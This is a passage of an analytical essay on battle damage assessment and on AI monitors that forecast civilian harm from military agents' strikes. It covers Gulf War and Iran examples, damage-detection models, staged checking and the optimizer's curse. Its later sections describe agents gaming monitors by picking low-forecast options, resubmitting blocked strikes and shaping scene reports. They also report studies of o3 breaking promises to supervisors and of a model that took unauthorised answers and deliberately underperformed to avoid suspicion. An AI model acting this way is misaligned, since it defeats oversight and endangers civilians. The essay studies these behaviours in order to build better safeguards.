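The best official evidence on the accuracy of battle damage assessment (BDA) comes from the 1991 war against Iraq, and it mostly shows that BDA was inaccurate. Before the ground attack, General Norman Schwarzkopf's staff estimated that air strikes had destroyed 388 tanks in three Republican Guard divisions. A House Armed Services Committee study later examined aerial photographs of the same divisions and found the estimate at least 100% and perhaps 134% too high, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Gulf War Report Pushes US to Try to Find Better Ways*. The real number was therefore between about 166 and 194.

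Commanders had roughly planned to start the ground war once air attacks had destroyed half of Iraq's ground equipment. With an error of that size, actual destruction could have been 25% or less when reports put it at 50%. The coalition was so much stronger that the mistake did not matter.

Much of the trouble came from pilots' reports. The A-10 attack aircraft had no gun camera, so nobody could check what its pilots said they had hit. At first, Army intelligence officers counted 75% of the kills that A-10 pilots claimed. CIA staff with access to satellite photographs complained that the claims were wildly inaccurate, and by the end of the war the official tally included only a third of the claimed kills.

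This discount was a crude form of the correction a monitor would make. Like any flat correction, it was flawed because it cut an excellent pilot's claims as much as a careless one's. Commanders also changed the method repeatedly during the war. Each change may have been right, but figures from different weeks then measured different things, so a monitor should rescore its old forecasts whenever the method of assessment changes.

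The Army was in charge of the assessment and had as strong a reason as anyone to want the truth, because its soldiers would have to fight whatever tanks survived. The overestimates therefore can't simply be blamed on airmen who wanted credit. The committee found that the Army "had little idea of how to do this" and that no doctrine for damage assessment existed, according to The Roanoke Times' *Report Says Air Attack Successes Overstated* (1993). An independent assessor helps only if it has a method, which doctrine has since supplied, and its own source of evidence.

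Precise weapons made some damage harder to assess. A guided weapon can destroy a tank and leave only a small hole, so the wreck looks like a working tank from above. Crews sometimes bombed such wrecks again. GAO's *Operation Desert Storm* (1996), a review by the auditing agency of the US Congress, concluded that the lack of timely damage assessments led to needless repeat strikes, which raised costs and exposed crews to unnecessary risk. A wrong assessment can also endanger civilians by prompting another strike.

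GAO's attempt to match weapons with results shows a problem with training a model on combat records. The auditors combined a database of more than a million pieces of strike information on 862 targets with the Defense Intelligence Agency's damage reports. Those reports did not cover every strategic target, and they could not show which kind of weapon had done the damage when several kinds had hit the same target. Similarly, if three of an agent's strikes hit one command post and the assessment records only "destroyed", the monitor cannot determine which of the three forecasts was right unless someone looked at the site between strikes, and a fast campaign may not leave time for that.

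A year later, GAO's *Operation Desert Storm* (1997) released details that had been classified. The F-117 stealth aircraft had hit its targets with 41% to 60% of its bombs, but the Pentagon, the Air Force and the main contractor had all reported 80%. For every 100 bombs, an effect model built on the reported rate would predict 20 misses instead of the actual 40 to 59, so it could underestimate the risk to nearby homes.

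The same review shows that an accurate assessment can still mislead. Assessors concluded that air strikes had destroyed 16 of the 21 sites that planners had classed as nuclear, biological or chemical facilities. But planners had not identified Khamisiyah as such a facility during the war, and UN inspectors later found that chemical weapons had been present there. Even if the strikes had destroyed all 21 sites, that count would have been a poor measure of what remained of Iraq's chemical weapons.

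### Iran's nuclear sites and missile tunnels

Sensors have improved greatly since 1991, but many important targets are now underground. On June 22, 2025, US forces struck three Iranian nuclear sites. President Trump said the attack had "obliterated" the nuclear programme. According to Just Security's *Intelligence Implications of the Shifting Iran Strike Narrative*, Defense Secretary Hegseth cited American, Israeli and international reports that the attack had severely damaged the programme and set it back by years. A leaked preliminary assessment from the Defense Intelligence Agency had put the delay at months.

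The three phases of BDA explain part of this disagreement. Bombs had blown the concrete caps off ventilation shafts, and later bombs had gone down the shafts and exploded deep underground. Satellites could photograph the holes, but nobody outside could see what had happened to the machinery below, so analysts had to infer the functional damage. The effect on the whole programme also depended on about 900 pounds of highly enriched uranium. Michigan Public's *Pentagon chief* (2025) noted that its whereabouts were unknown, so even an entirely correct physical assessment could leave the effect on the programme uncertain.

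The 30,000-pound GBU-57 bomb had gone through years of tests but had never been used in combat, so its effect model was not based on any combat results. The results of its first combat use were almost impossible to observe.

General Caine declined to assess the damage, saying "We don't grade our own homework", and left the job to the intelligence agencies. Likewise, neither the team that builds an agent nor the unit that uses it should decide whether the agent's forecasts came true. A separate assessor can still come under pressure. Just Security describes damage assessments as "iterative, fragmentary", and warns that overstated early claims make people less willing to revisit their first conclusions. A monitor should keep every version of an assessment and rescore the forecast after each revision, so that the record can change without anyone having to admit a mistake.

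The dispute returned on a larger scale in 2026. In March Hegseth said that US strikes were "overwhelmingly" destroying Iran's missile and drone programmes. By early April a US intelligence assessment had found more than half of Iran's missile launchers and thousands of its attack drones intact, according to people who described it to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). On April 8, just after a ceasefire was announced, Hegseth and Caine said Iran's drones and weapons stocks were mostly gone. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon brass tout destruction of Iran's drone arsenal* (2026) noted that the damage assessments were still to come.

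Caine's figures also did not separate missile sites that US forces had destroyed from those they had damaged or buried, according to FDD's Long War Journal (2026). The distinction mattered because classified assessments from early May found that Iran had regained access to 30 of its 33 missile sites along the Strait of Hormuz, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. The New Arab's *Despite Trump's claims, US intelligence says Iran retains 70% of missile arsenal* adds that Iran was thought to have kept about 70% of its mobile launchers and of its prewar missiles. The Pentagon disputed such reports, according to the Washington Examiner's *Iran deja vu* (2026).

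Outsiders cannot settle this, because officials gave totals without explaining how they reached them and the contrary evidence comes from leaks. Some of the disagreement may arise because the reports describe different dates. A tunnel with a buried entrance was out of action in April but back in use in May, after Iranian crews had dug it out, so both reports could be right. The second phase of BDA includes repair time for this reason, and a monitor should forecast and score that too. But different dates do not explain the launchers that were apparently intact while the strikes were still going on.

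Indirect evidence was little help. On March 31 Hegseth pointed out that Iran had fired fewer missiles and drones in the past day than in any other 24 hours of the war. That could mean that most of the launchers had been destroyed, or that their crews were hiding or saving missiles for later.

There is more agreement about damage to targets in plain view. A US official told CBS News that damage assessments showed the destruction of much of Iran's conventional navy, and sunken ships are hard to recover. A monitor will likewise get reliable feedback on its forecasts for ships and bridges, but poor feedback for tunnels and the insides of buildings. Its developers should therefore report accuracy separately for each type of target, never as a single figure for all of them.

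The disputes were about missiles, but these errors also affect civilian protection. If strikes disable tunnels for three weeks when planners expected three years, the planners have accepted civilian deaths for much less military advantage than they thought. Someone should score the forecasts of advantage as well as those of harm.

### Reading damage from images with AI

AI could speed up the image-based part of the assessment. Researchers commonly train models for this on xBD, a public dataset of satellite images taken before and after natural disasters, with labels for more than 800,000 buildings. A model compares the two images of each building and picks one of the dataset's four labels: no damage, minor damage, major damage or destroyed.

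The usual test can overstate how well these models perform, because its images come from the same disasters as the training data. In *Assessing Out-of-Domain Generalization for Robust Building Damage Detection* (2020), Benson and Ecker tested two strong models on disasters that were absent from training, and performance fell substantially. A model's score on familiar disasters also did not predict its score on new ones, so a relief agency could not rely on the usual ranking to choose a model. Newer models may transfer better, but testing on unseen disasters is still the right approach for a military buyer, because the next war will probably be somewhere the training data does not cover.

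Bomb damage can be harder to see from above than damage from an earthquake or a flood, which affects whole districts. A bomb with a delayed fuse can pass through a roof, leave a hole a metre wide and kill everyone on the ground floor, and a model trained on hurricanes may well label the building as having minor damage. Cloud and smoke also obscure images from ordinary cameras, as they did in 1991. A newer collection, *BRIGHT* (2025), pairs ordinary images from before an event with radar images from after it, because radar works through cloud and at night. It also includes explosions and armed conflict.

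Unlike a relief agency, a monitor knows where to look. Suppose a model wrongly marks 5% of intact buildings as damaged. It would produce about 2,500 false reports across a city of 50,000 buildings, but only one or two among the 30 buildings nearest a strike. An analyst can check those by eye in a few minutes.

Even a perfect reading of the image would not show who was inside. These models may be most useful for choosing which sites people should investigate. If the house next door was forecast to survive but the image shows that it has fallen, someone should find out who lived there. The developers should also keep the assessing model separate from the one that made the forecast. If both learned from the same images to mistake a certain type of building for a warehouse, the assessment would repeat the forecast's error instead of revealing it.

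### When the harm cannot be undone

A damage assessment comes too late for the people a strike has killed, but it can be used to direct help to survivors, establish who was responsible, and support claims for compensation. It is useful to a monitor mainly for preventing the agent from repeating an error, so its value depends on how many more actions the agent takes before the assessment arrives.

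Suppose that, because of an outdated population table, the forecast civilian harm from each strike on a certain type of building is near zero, when in fact one strike in ten harms civilians. If an agent makes 100 such strikes a day and assessments take three days, it will have made 300 before the first result comes back, and about 30 of them will have harmed civilians. Learning faster from the results would not have prevented any of this harm, because none of them had arrived yet.

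A limit on unassessed strikes would help more. The monitor could allow the agent 20 strikes of this type and then refer the rest to a person until assessments of the first 20 had come in. On average, two of the 20 would have done harm, and the assessments would have a good chance of revealing at least one of them. The limit could rise as good results accumulated, but it should fall when the agent moves to a new city or a new kind of target, because the old results are weak evidence about those.

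The limit is useful only if the assessments can detect the harm. Twenty reports of "no civilian harm observed" from a drone circling at 20,000 feet would release the next batch of strikes without showing that the first batch was harmless. For strikes on occupied buildings, the monitor should wait for evidence about the people, such as hospital records or a call to a local official. If that evidence is unavailable, the monitor should not credit the agent with a clean record.

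Some errors are too harmful to learn from by trial and error. One missile on a full school, or one self-copying program that reaches a country's hospitals, may do more harm than a thousand accurate forecasts could prevent. The forecast for such an action must be shown to be good enough before the first attempt, with evidence from past strikes, replicas and exercises. If that evidence does not exist, the monitor should refer the action to a person and report that its forecast is untested.

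## The time and computing that forecasts cost

Good evidence takes time to gather, and an agent's target may be gone by then. A forecast imposes four burdens: collecting current information, having people review it, delaying the mission, and running the effect model. Reducing one may not reduce the others. For example, a faster computer won't shorten a night of surveillance or the wait for a general's approval.

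### Collecting current information

The Joint Chiefs of Staff call collateral damage estimates "perishable". A count of the people in a house is out of date as soon as somebody walks in, and a drone that watches one house all night can't watch another. Even so, checking for civilians may be the best use of extra time. A CNA analysis of more than 2,000 incidents of civilian harm found that most involved gaps in what forces knew about the civilians around them.

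Searching records takes fewer resources than surveillance. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* describes a Palantir tool that looks for schools, hospitals and homes within a set distance of a proposed target. The tool always searches the no-strike list, but the user chooses the distance, the other data sources and how many times to run the check. Two headquarters could therefore both report a completed check after running very different searches.

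A slow forecast can also become outdated while it runs. If a two-hour forecast starts from an image taken at 6 p.m., its result at 8 p.m. is based on the people who were there at 6. The monitor should finish with a quick comparison against a new image.

### Review by people and delay to the mission

Published times for US strikes cover the whole approval process, not the damage estimate alone. Newman, Sokoly and colleagues (*Time Sensitive/Dynamic Targeting Analysis Techniques and Results*, 2005) simulated how an air operations centre handles urgent targets. In a sample result, the time from a target's nomination to the order to attack ranged from 8 to 29 minutes and averaged 20. General John Jumper set the Air Force's goal of "single digit minutes" in 1999.

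Other targets have taken far longer to approve. David Deptula, a retired general who led early air operations in Afghanistan, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that in 2015 getting a target in Syria approved could take more than 45 days. He blamed rules that, for some targets, required complete certainty that there would be no collateral damage.

AI has probably shortened some of this work. A former NATO general involved with Maven said that tasks that once took dozens of people tens of hours "could be boiled down to two minutes", according to The Economist's *Intelligence software led to military targeting machines*. It is unclear from the quotation how much of the saved time had been spent checking for civilians.

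Speeding up one step may also just move the queue to a later one. Newman and colleagues warn that a new system can work very well and still produce no overall gain. An officer who spends 15 minutes on each case a monitor refers can handle four an hour, whether the forecast took ten minutes or ten seconds.

Hurried reviews have become more common. In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US forces treated about 840 missions as dynamic or time-sensitive, out of some 30,000 nominated targets. In the 2026 Iran campaign, nearly a third of the targets were dynamic, although the definitions may differ.

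The harm caused by delay is hard to measure. Deptula believes that approval rules made the US miss its chance to kill Mullah Omar in 2001, and asks how many people died as a result, which nobody can know.

### Detailed simulations and faster substitutes

A detailed blast simulation calculates the pressure at many points, moment by moment, as the blast reflects off walls and bends around corners. Jing, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Deep Surrogate Model for Robust and Generalizable Long-Term Blast Wave Prediction*, trained a neural network to imitate such a simulation. For a blast among buildings, the simulation took 2,416 seconds (about 40 minutes) and the network took 12.8 seconds, making the network 189 times faster.

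The network's pressures differed from the simulation's by 1.9% on average for an arrangement of buildings that was not in its training data. In tests with two large charges, the average error was between 4% and 5%, with a peak of 12%. For one new explosion site, the average error was below 1%, but at the worst moment the network's predictions captured only 45% of the variation in pressure across the scene. An error that large would matter much more as the blast hit a wall than after it had passed.

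The speed comparison also leaves out the time needed to produce the first ten steps of the blast, which the network needs before it can predict the rest. If the detailed simulation produces these steps at its average speed, they add about 86 seconds, so a forecast takes nearly 100 seconds. The scenes were also simple, at 64 metres across with buildings no more than three metres high. The network predicted only one horizontal slice of the air and did not predict collapsing walls or injuries.

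Even so, the time saved matters for a monitor that needs a range of outcomes. Running the effect model 1,000 times on one computer would take about 28 days with the detailed simulation. With the network, it would take about three and a half hours, or a little over a day if every run needed its own first ten steps.

The network in *Deep Learning-Based Prediction of High Explosive Induced Fluid Dynamics* (2025) can predict any moment in an explosion directly, so it doesn't need a simulated start and its errors don't build up from step to step. The simulation it replaces takes about ten minutes on one processor. Both studies compared the network with a simulation, not with measurements from real explosions, so even a network that matched its simulation perfectly would repeat the simulation's mistakes.

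Learned substitutes for simulations also have to be trained. For ordinary fluid flow, *Learning the solution operator of two-dimensional incompressible Navier-Stokes equations* (2023) reports that, after about five days of training, a network took 6 milliseconds to do what a simulation did in 10 to 60 minutes. An armed force could train networks before a war for the weapons and buildings it expected, but it would have less time to train them for those it did not expect.

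The US military already does some of the slow work behind forecasts in advance. *Joint Technical Coordinating Group for Munitions Effectiveness (JTCG/ME) Program*, a report from the Pentagon's testing office (DOT&E), describes a store of "pre-generated weaponeering results" and tests in which engineers set off a munition buried under a two-storey building to measure the debris. Collateral damage software uses data from this test programme, so analysts don't have to model the explosion themselves.

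Under the Joint Chiefs' method, analysts can also prepare for a moving vehicle by drawing a circle with the hazard radius around each civilian building along its likely route. During the attack, someone only has to judge whether the vehicle will be outside those circles when the weapon explodes.

Torres-Carrasquillo, Martínez-Martínez and colleagues (2025), in *Regressionally-Estimated, CDE-Optimized, Integrated Into Launch (RECOIL) Weaponeering*, note that the usual planning software is unavailable during dynamic targeting, which makes up most of the AC-130 gunship's work. They trained small models to run on the aircraft. The models' probability estimates were off by about 4 percentage points on average, which the researchers consider acceptable in flight. The reported accuracy is for effects on targets, not harm to civilians nearby.

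### DreamGuard

Forecasting also adds to the computing that monitors for software agents need. In tests by Zhao and colleagues, digital tasks with a blocking monitor used about six times as many tokens as tasks with no forecasts. *DreamGuard* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) replaces the language model's written predictions with a small recurrent network, which keeps a fixed-size summary of events and updates it after each step.

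A language model still reads the task, the latest observation and the proposed action, but it only converts them into numbers and writes no text. The recurrent network then predicts what its summary would be after the action. From that prediction, DreamGuard calculates one score for the risk that the action will cause immediate harm and another for the risk that the agent is heading towards harm. The second score is meant for cases where each step may look routine, such as when an agent finds an internal file, moves it to a shared folder and later creates a public link to it. DreamGuard combines the scores and allows, holds or blocks the action.

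Each DreamGuard check took about 25 milliseconds on one high-end graphics processor. SafePred took 424 times as long on average. Across four sets of recorded tasks, DreamGuard flagged 74% to 96% of the unsafe runs and wrongly flagged 4% to 29% of the safe ones. It did best on the set that also supplied its training data, where, judging by the percentages, the researchers apparently tested only 27 safe and 27 unsafe runs.

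Lin and colleagues also tested the monitors on a live agent, using 48 unsafe cases and 52 harmless ones.

| Monitor | Unsafe cases handled safely | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18.8% | 94.2% |
| SafePred | 41.7% | 67.3% |
| TS-Guard | 66.7% | 90.4% |
| DreamGuard | 72.9% | 90.4% |

DreamGuard beats TS-Guard, which checks actions without forecasting, by only three cases. A separate test gives better evidence that prediction helps. When the researchers made DreamGuard score the current state instead of the predicted one, it caught almost as many unsafe runs, but its false alarm rate rose from 9.8% to 25.4%.

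DreamGuard produces only risk scores, so an officer could not learn from it which building would be hit or how many people might be inside, and analysts could not compare the scores with a casualty count afterwards. A military version might be more useful for quickly deciding which actions need a fuller forecast.

### Staged checking

In staged checking, every action gets a quick test that needs little computing, and only the doubtful ones get slower, more detailed forecasts. The five levels of collateral damage estimation already work this way, since an analyst can normally stop at the first "low" rating.

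Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 actions in a day. The monitor spends one second checking each action, runs a ten-minute model on 100 of them, and does a two-hour study of 10.

| Check | Actions | Time for each | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick check | 1,000 | 1 second | 17 minutes |
| Effect model | 100 | 10 minutes | 16.7 hours |
| Full study | 10 | 2 hours | 20 hours |

The total is about 37 hours of processing, which two computers could finish in a day. Giving every action the full study would take 2,000 hours of processing, which would require 84 computers to finish in a day.

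Deptula expects a war with China to involve thousands or even tens of thousands of targets a day, and doubts that tools for limiting civilian harm would apply. Computing time alone would not rule out such tools. At 10,000 actions a day, the staged scheme would need about 370 hours of processing, which 16 computers could do in a day. If an officer spent half an hour reviewing each of the 100 full studies, that would take 50 hours, which seven officers could cover in eight-hour shifts.

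But the scheme misses any dangerous action that the first check fails to flag. Suppose 20 of the 1,000 actions are dangerous and the quick check notices 14. The other six go ahead, however good the two-hour study is. Sending 300 actions to the ten-minute model instead of 100 might catch 19 of the 20. The total would rise to about 70 hours, which is still less than 4% of the time needed to give every action the two-hour study.

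The first check should therefore be cautious. Level 1 of the US method, for example, uses a radius large enough for almost any conventional weapon. Some actions, such as attacks on dual-use sites, should go straight to a full study.

A cautious radius doesn't help when the records are wrong. At Minab, a quick search of the targeting database would have found nothing unusual about the school. To find actions cleared by mistake, the monitor could send a random ten of the 900 cleared each day to the ten-minute model. If six in every 900 were dangerous, a month of these checks would include about two dangerous actions. The checks would take 100 minutes of processing a day. They could catch errors like the one at Minab only if they used different records.

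### When to forecast further

More forecasting is worthwhile when the harm it is likely to prevent outweighs the cost of waiting:

chance that the forecast stops a harmful action × harm avoided > expected harm from waiting

Under this rule, a forecast has value only if it can change the decision. For example, if a strike is already far over its limit, estimating the blast more precisely wastes time. Extra work is most useful when the forecast is close to a limit or the monitor knows little about the scene.

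For a planned strike, waiting often does very little harm. Suppose there is a 5% chance that families have moved in beside an ammunition store, and that the strike would kill 30 people if they have. A two-hour study would have an 80% chance of revealing the families if they are there, so it would prevent 0.05 × 0.8 × 30 = 1.2 deaths on average. If the strike is due tomorrow, the monitor should run the study.

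The answer may be different when troops are under fire. Suppose a ten-minute forecast would prevent 0.3 civilian deaths on average, but one soldier would die during the wait. Under the rule, it is then better to decide now. This calculation gives soldiers' and civilians' lives equal weight, and people should choose the weighting before the operation. The Joint Chiefs state that their method does not limit the right of self-defence, including when troops are in contact with the enemy, but the law of war still applies.

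A monitor needs to forecast the harm from waiting as well as the effects of a strike, because waiting is not always dangerous, even for troops under fire. In 2010 Houston Cantwell, now a retired general, was flying one of two F-16s escorting an Army convoy in Afghanistan when enemy fighters attacked the convoy from four directions in a town. Cantwell told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the pilots did not drop their 500-pound bombs because they feared for civilians nearby, and the enemy fire did not seem to be killing anyone. A gunship arrived 15 minutes later and destroyed the firing positions. At Mosul, by contrast, planners made no estimate just before the strike because they considered the snipers an immediate threat.

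If an incoming missile will hit a town in 40 seconds, a model that takes ten minutes to run is useless, but a one-second check that the object is not an airliner may still be worth making. Before any missile is launched, planners should work out where debris from an interception would fall, so that the monitor only has to look up the answer.

### When time runs out

Sometimes a forecast will not finish before someone has to act, or the monitor will lose its connection to the agent. If the monitor holds every action in these cases, it will sometimes hold a strike that would have stopped a rocket crew from killing people in a town, but if it allows every action, it will sometimes let an agent kill a family that another minute of checking would have found.

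Commanders should choose the default in advance for each type of action. Holding makes sense for an attack that the agent could carry out later. Allowing the shot may be safer when an interceptor is aimed at a missile in airspace closed to civilian aircraft. The monitor should use its own sensor data to determine which case applies.

When troops are under fire, the monitor could refer the decision to the aircrew or the controller on the ground, who would make a field estimate, although this carries more risk. The Field Artillery Association's *The Emergence of Armed Drones and Today’s Collateral Damage Problem* argues that the full US method was developed for slower campaigns and cannot adequately handle dynamic targets.

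There may also be a safer action than the one the agent proposed. The monitor could allow a smaller weapon that it has already checked, or have the drone keep the target in view while the forecast finishes.

The monitor should record every case in which time ran out before it finished a forecast. If this happens with 200 of 1,000 actions, the monitor is making a fifth of its decisions by default, and tests of the forecasts' accuracy don't cover those decisions. The force then needs to give the monitor more computing power or slow the agent down.

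## Agents that distort the forecasts used to judge them

An effect model that is accurate for strikes that people plan can still underestimate the harm from strikes that an agent proposes, because the agent chooses which actions reach the monitor and can favour those whose predicted harm is too low. This can happen by chance alone. Training can make it worse, and a capable agent might also influence the forecasts on purpose.

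### Why the lowest forecast is usually too low

Suppose an agent has 20 ways to attack a command post, using different weapons, angles and times of day. Each would really cause 5 casualties. The effect model is right on average, but its forecasts vary around 5 with a standard deviation of 2, so about two-thirds of them fall between 3 and 7. The agent picks the option with the lowest forecast. On average, that forecast is:

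5 − 1.87 × 2 ≈ 1.3 casualties

On average, the lowest of 20 random draws from a bell curve is 1.87 standard deviations below the mean. The strike still causes 5 casualties, nearly four times the forecast. About 12% of the time, the lowest forecast would be zero or less.

Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*. They showed that people who pick the option with the best estimate should expect a worse result than estimated, even if every estimate is unbiased. The gap grows with the number of options. The table uses the same figures and adds a monitor that allows any strike with a forecast of 3 or less.

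| Options the agent compares | Average of the lowest forecast | Chance that at least one option passes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0 | 16% |
| 3 | 3.3 | 40% |
| 10 | 1.9 | 82% |
| 20 | 1.3 | 97% |

The monitor would stop a single proposal 84% of the time, but an agent that compares 20 options almost always finds one that passes. The same thing happens if the agent keeps revising a blocked strike until the monitor allows it. A monitor therefore needs a count of the options the agent considered and the versions it has already submitted.

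*The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, points out that the choice may be perfectly good and that the mistake is believing the estimate attached to it. This may not matter much for an agent that only has to rank its options, but it matters a great deal for a monitor, which compares the estimate with a limit.

The effect is smaller when the options' true outcomes differ. Suppose three strikes would actually cause 3, 5 and 7 casualties, and the forecast errors are the same as before. Smith and Winkler's (2007) corrected figures for three options imply that the agent picks the best strike 73% of the time, and that the forecast for the strike it picks is still about 1.1 casualties too low on average. Their original figures, which came from a faulty simulation, put this gap at less than half that size.

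The effect is also smaller when the forecasts share errors. If all 20 options rely on the same population table, a mistake in the table moves all the forecasts together, so the agent cannot get a lower forecast from that mistake by choosing a different option. If shared mistakes caused half of the variance in the example, the lowest forecast would average about 2.4 instead of 1.3. Shared mistakes could still make every forecast too low.

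### Correcting the estimate

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to move each estimate towards the average for similar options, which statisticians call shrinkage:

corrected forecast = average + w × (forecast − average)

w = variance of the true values ÷ (variance of the true values + variance of the errors)

The variance is the square of the standard deviation. In the first example, all the options really cause 5 casualties, so the true values have no variance and w is zero. The correction changes every forecast to 5, the true value.

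Now suppose the true figures vary around 5 with a standard deviation of 1. The errors still have a standard deviation of 2, so w is 1 ÷ (1 + 4), or 0.2. The lowest of 20 forecasts now averages about 0.8, and the correction raises it to 5 + 0.2 × (0.8 − 5), or about 4.2, which is also the average number of casualties the chosen strike would cause. Choosing the strike with the lowest forecast therefore reduces casualties by about 0.8 on average compared with choosing at random, while the uncorrected forecast implies a reduction of about 4.2.

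The correction should be stronger for less reliable forecasts. Suppose the true figures for a group of targets vary around 5 with a standard deviation of 2. One strike has a forecast of 1 based on old images, with a standard error of 4, and another has a forecast of 3 based on a week of surveillance, with a standard error of 1. Shrinking the forecasts toward 5 gives 4.2 for the first strike and 3.4 for the second, so the second is the better choice despite its higher original forecast. The correction also removes an agent's incentive to prefer targets that nobody has examined closely.

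Shrinkage can make a forecast worse when the average is wrong. Suppose analysts calculated the average of 5 casualties from strikes in thinly populated districts, and the agent moves to a crowded city where similar strikes cause 12. With w at 0.2, the correction would turn a forecast of 10 into 6, which is further from 12 than the raw forecast was. Analysts can estimate a separate average for each city, but they need damage assessments from that city first.

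The shrinkage formula also works best when errors roughly follow a bell curve, which the worst errors in war do not. Suppose an agent has 1,000 possible targets, and 50 of them are next to unrecorded shelters. As a result, 30 of those 50 wrongly get a forecast of zero. Of the other 950, 95 correctly get a forecast of zero. If the agent picks only targets with a forecast of zero, 30 out of 125, or nearly one in four, are next to an unrecorded shelter, compared with one in twenty of all the targets. Shrinkage adjusts all 125 forecasts in the same way, so someone has to check the targets to find the 30 wrong forecasts.

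### Training an agent on the forecasts

Training can involve millions of attempts, which makes it a much larger search than comparing 20 options. In reinforcement learning, developers score a model's attempts at a task and adjust the model so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more common. Developers who want a careful agent might well give higher scores to attempts for which the effect model predicts less harm.

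Suppose the agent can silence an enemy radio station in two ways. Bombing it is forecast to cause 4 casualties and does cause 4. Cutting the district's power is forecast to cause none but causes 9, because a hospital loses power and the effect model doesn't account for that. An agent trained on the forecasts will learn to cut the power, even if it doesn't know that the hospital exists. It can learn this because the error is the same every time, whereas random errors change from case to case and leave no lasting pattern to learn.

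*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses an equation from population genetics to predict how such habits spread. Its inputs, measured before reinforcement learning starts, are how often the model already behaves in a certain way and how much better that behaviour scores than the alternatives. In the simplest equation of this type, the log-odds of the behaviour rise by a fixed amount with each batch of training. An early test could easily miss a habit that starts in 1% of attempts, but if its log-odds rise by 0.05 per batch, the habit reaches about 9% after 46 batches, 50% after 92 and 91% after 138.

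The Beam developers fitted the equation's one constant on a single training run. Its predictions of how much each part of the reward would improve correlated at 0.79 with the actual gains across 318 runs. With the same constant, the equation also predicted whether a misbehaviour would grow or shrink under different reward functions. A military developer could use this method to check whether a proposed reward would encourage a known fault, such as a preference for attacks on power supplies. The method would not help with an unnoticed flaw in the effect model, because nobody would know which behaviour to count.

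#### Agents that learn to please the grader

An agent could also learn to work out what its grader rewards and do that, which is more general than preferring one type of attack. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call this reward-seeking in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. Their definition of a grader includes a monitor that checks a model in use.

Reward-seeking is hard to detect because a model that seeks its grader's reward and one that does what its developers intend behave identically whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour. To tell the two apart, Højmark and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, gave two copies of the same model different beliefs by training them on different sets of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task by any means, while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other set reversed these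 preferences. If the copies' behaviour then differed in the direction of the preferences attributed to the grader, the model was following the grader.

They applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of a training run aimed at capabilities, before any safety training. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, and could finish the task only by breaking that promise.

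| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded task completion | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

A tester who did not know about the other column could mistake the late version's 9% for excellent behaviour. In a second test, which tempted the model to falsify reports to a regulator, the gap was also small for the early version and large for the late one. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), the researchers' summary of the work, describes a simpler case. When a user asked a late version for a random odd number, but a stray block of data suggested that a grader rewarded even ones, the model answered 4.

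These results come from tests of coding and honesty, and no one has run the same experiment with casualty forecasts. OpenAI would not release a model without safety training, so a finished product might behave better than the versions tested. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (2026), a researcher who writes as vigji looked for the same effect in Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find it. This shows that reinforcement learning does not always produce reward-seeking. Olmo's training differs from o3's in many ways, however, so the result does not show which kind of training avoids it.

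Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues, sets out a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. Such measurements could help explain why o3 and Olmo differ.

An earlier post, *Physics of RL*, uses a toy model to suggest that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely. A trick that works in one training task earns reward only in that task, while the habit of working out what the grader will reward can earn reward in every task. If practice in one task strengthens this habit in others, adding tasks strengthens it further, until it becomes more common than the separate tricks even if it was rare at first. The post notes that some of the toy model's assumptions are unrealistic, for example that getting better at doing a task directly does not help a model that reasons about reward.

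If more varied training does encourage reward-seeking, military developers face a difficult choice when an agent exploits a flaw in an effect model. Training the agent on more cities, weapons and kinds of target would probably remove its preference for cutting power. But if the same effect model graded every scenario, lowering the forecast would be the only strategy rewarded in all of them.

Developers could instead leave the forecast out of the reward and use it only in the monitor. This removes the direct pressure on the agent to distort the forecast, but developers lose a way to teach the agent caution. Some indirect pressure remains if they reward completed missions while the monitor is running, because the agent cannot complete a mission if the monitor blocks its actions. To avoid this, they would have to train the agent without that monitor, or with a different one.

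### Deliberate influence on a forecast

An agent that seeks reward has a reason to influence its monitor, and some AI systems have already altered their work with a checker in mind. Højmark and colleagues cite an Anthropic report on its Claude Mythos model. The model gained access to a task's correct answers without permission, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". No public evidence shows a military agent manipulating a casualty forecast in a similar way.

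A military agent could influence a forecast through how it describes the scene, categorizes the action or records the damage. If the effect model relies on the agent's report that a building is empty, the forecast can be no more reliable than that report. If the agent decides whether a strike is urgent, it also decides how much checking the strike gets. If the agent reports the results of its own actions, the people who correct the effect model may never learn of its errors.

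Bengio, Richardson and colleagues propose a way of storing evidence that would help with the scene description. Their AI predictor would record most statements as claims, noting who made each one and when, and would treat only information from sources such as direct measurements as fact. A monitor built this way would store "the agent reported at 9.40 p.m. that the building was empty" rather than "the building is empty", and then estimate how likely the report was to be true.

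They also want to train the predictor so that it is never rewarded for the effects of its forecasts. The predictor itself should then have no incentive to distort its answers, which matters if the monitor is as capable as the agent. But they assume that nobody has selected the data to mislead the predictor, and their argument does not cover honest mistakes caused by missing data. In war, the enemy has a strong incentive to mislead the predictor, and the agent might too.

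### A strike cell that claimed self-defence

People have avoided careful review of an action by reclassifying it. In 2021 *The New York Times* published two investigations of a secret American task force that directed air strikes against Islamic State in Syria. Ordinary strikes went through several checks meant to limit civilian deaths, but strikes in self-defence needed far fewer because troops under fire cannot wait.

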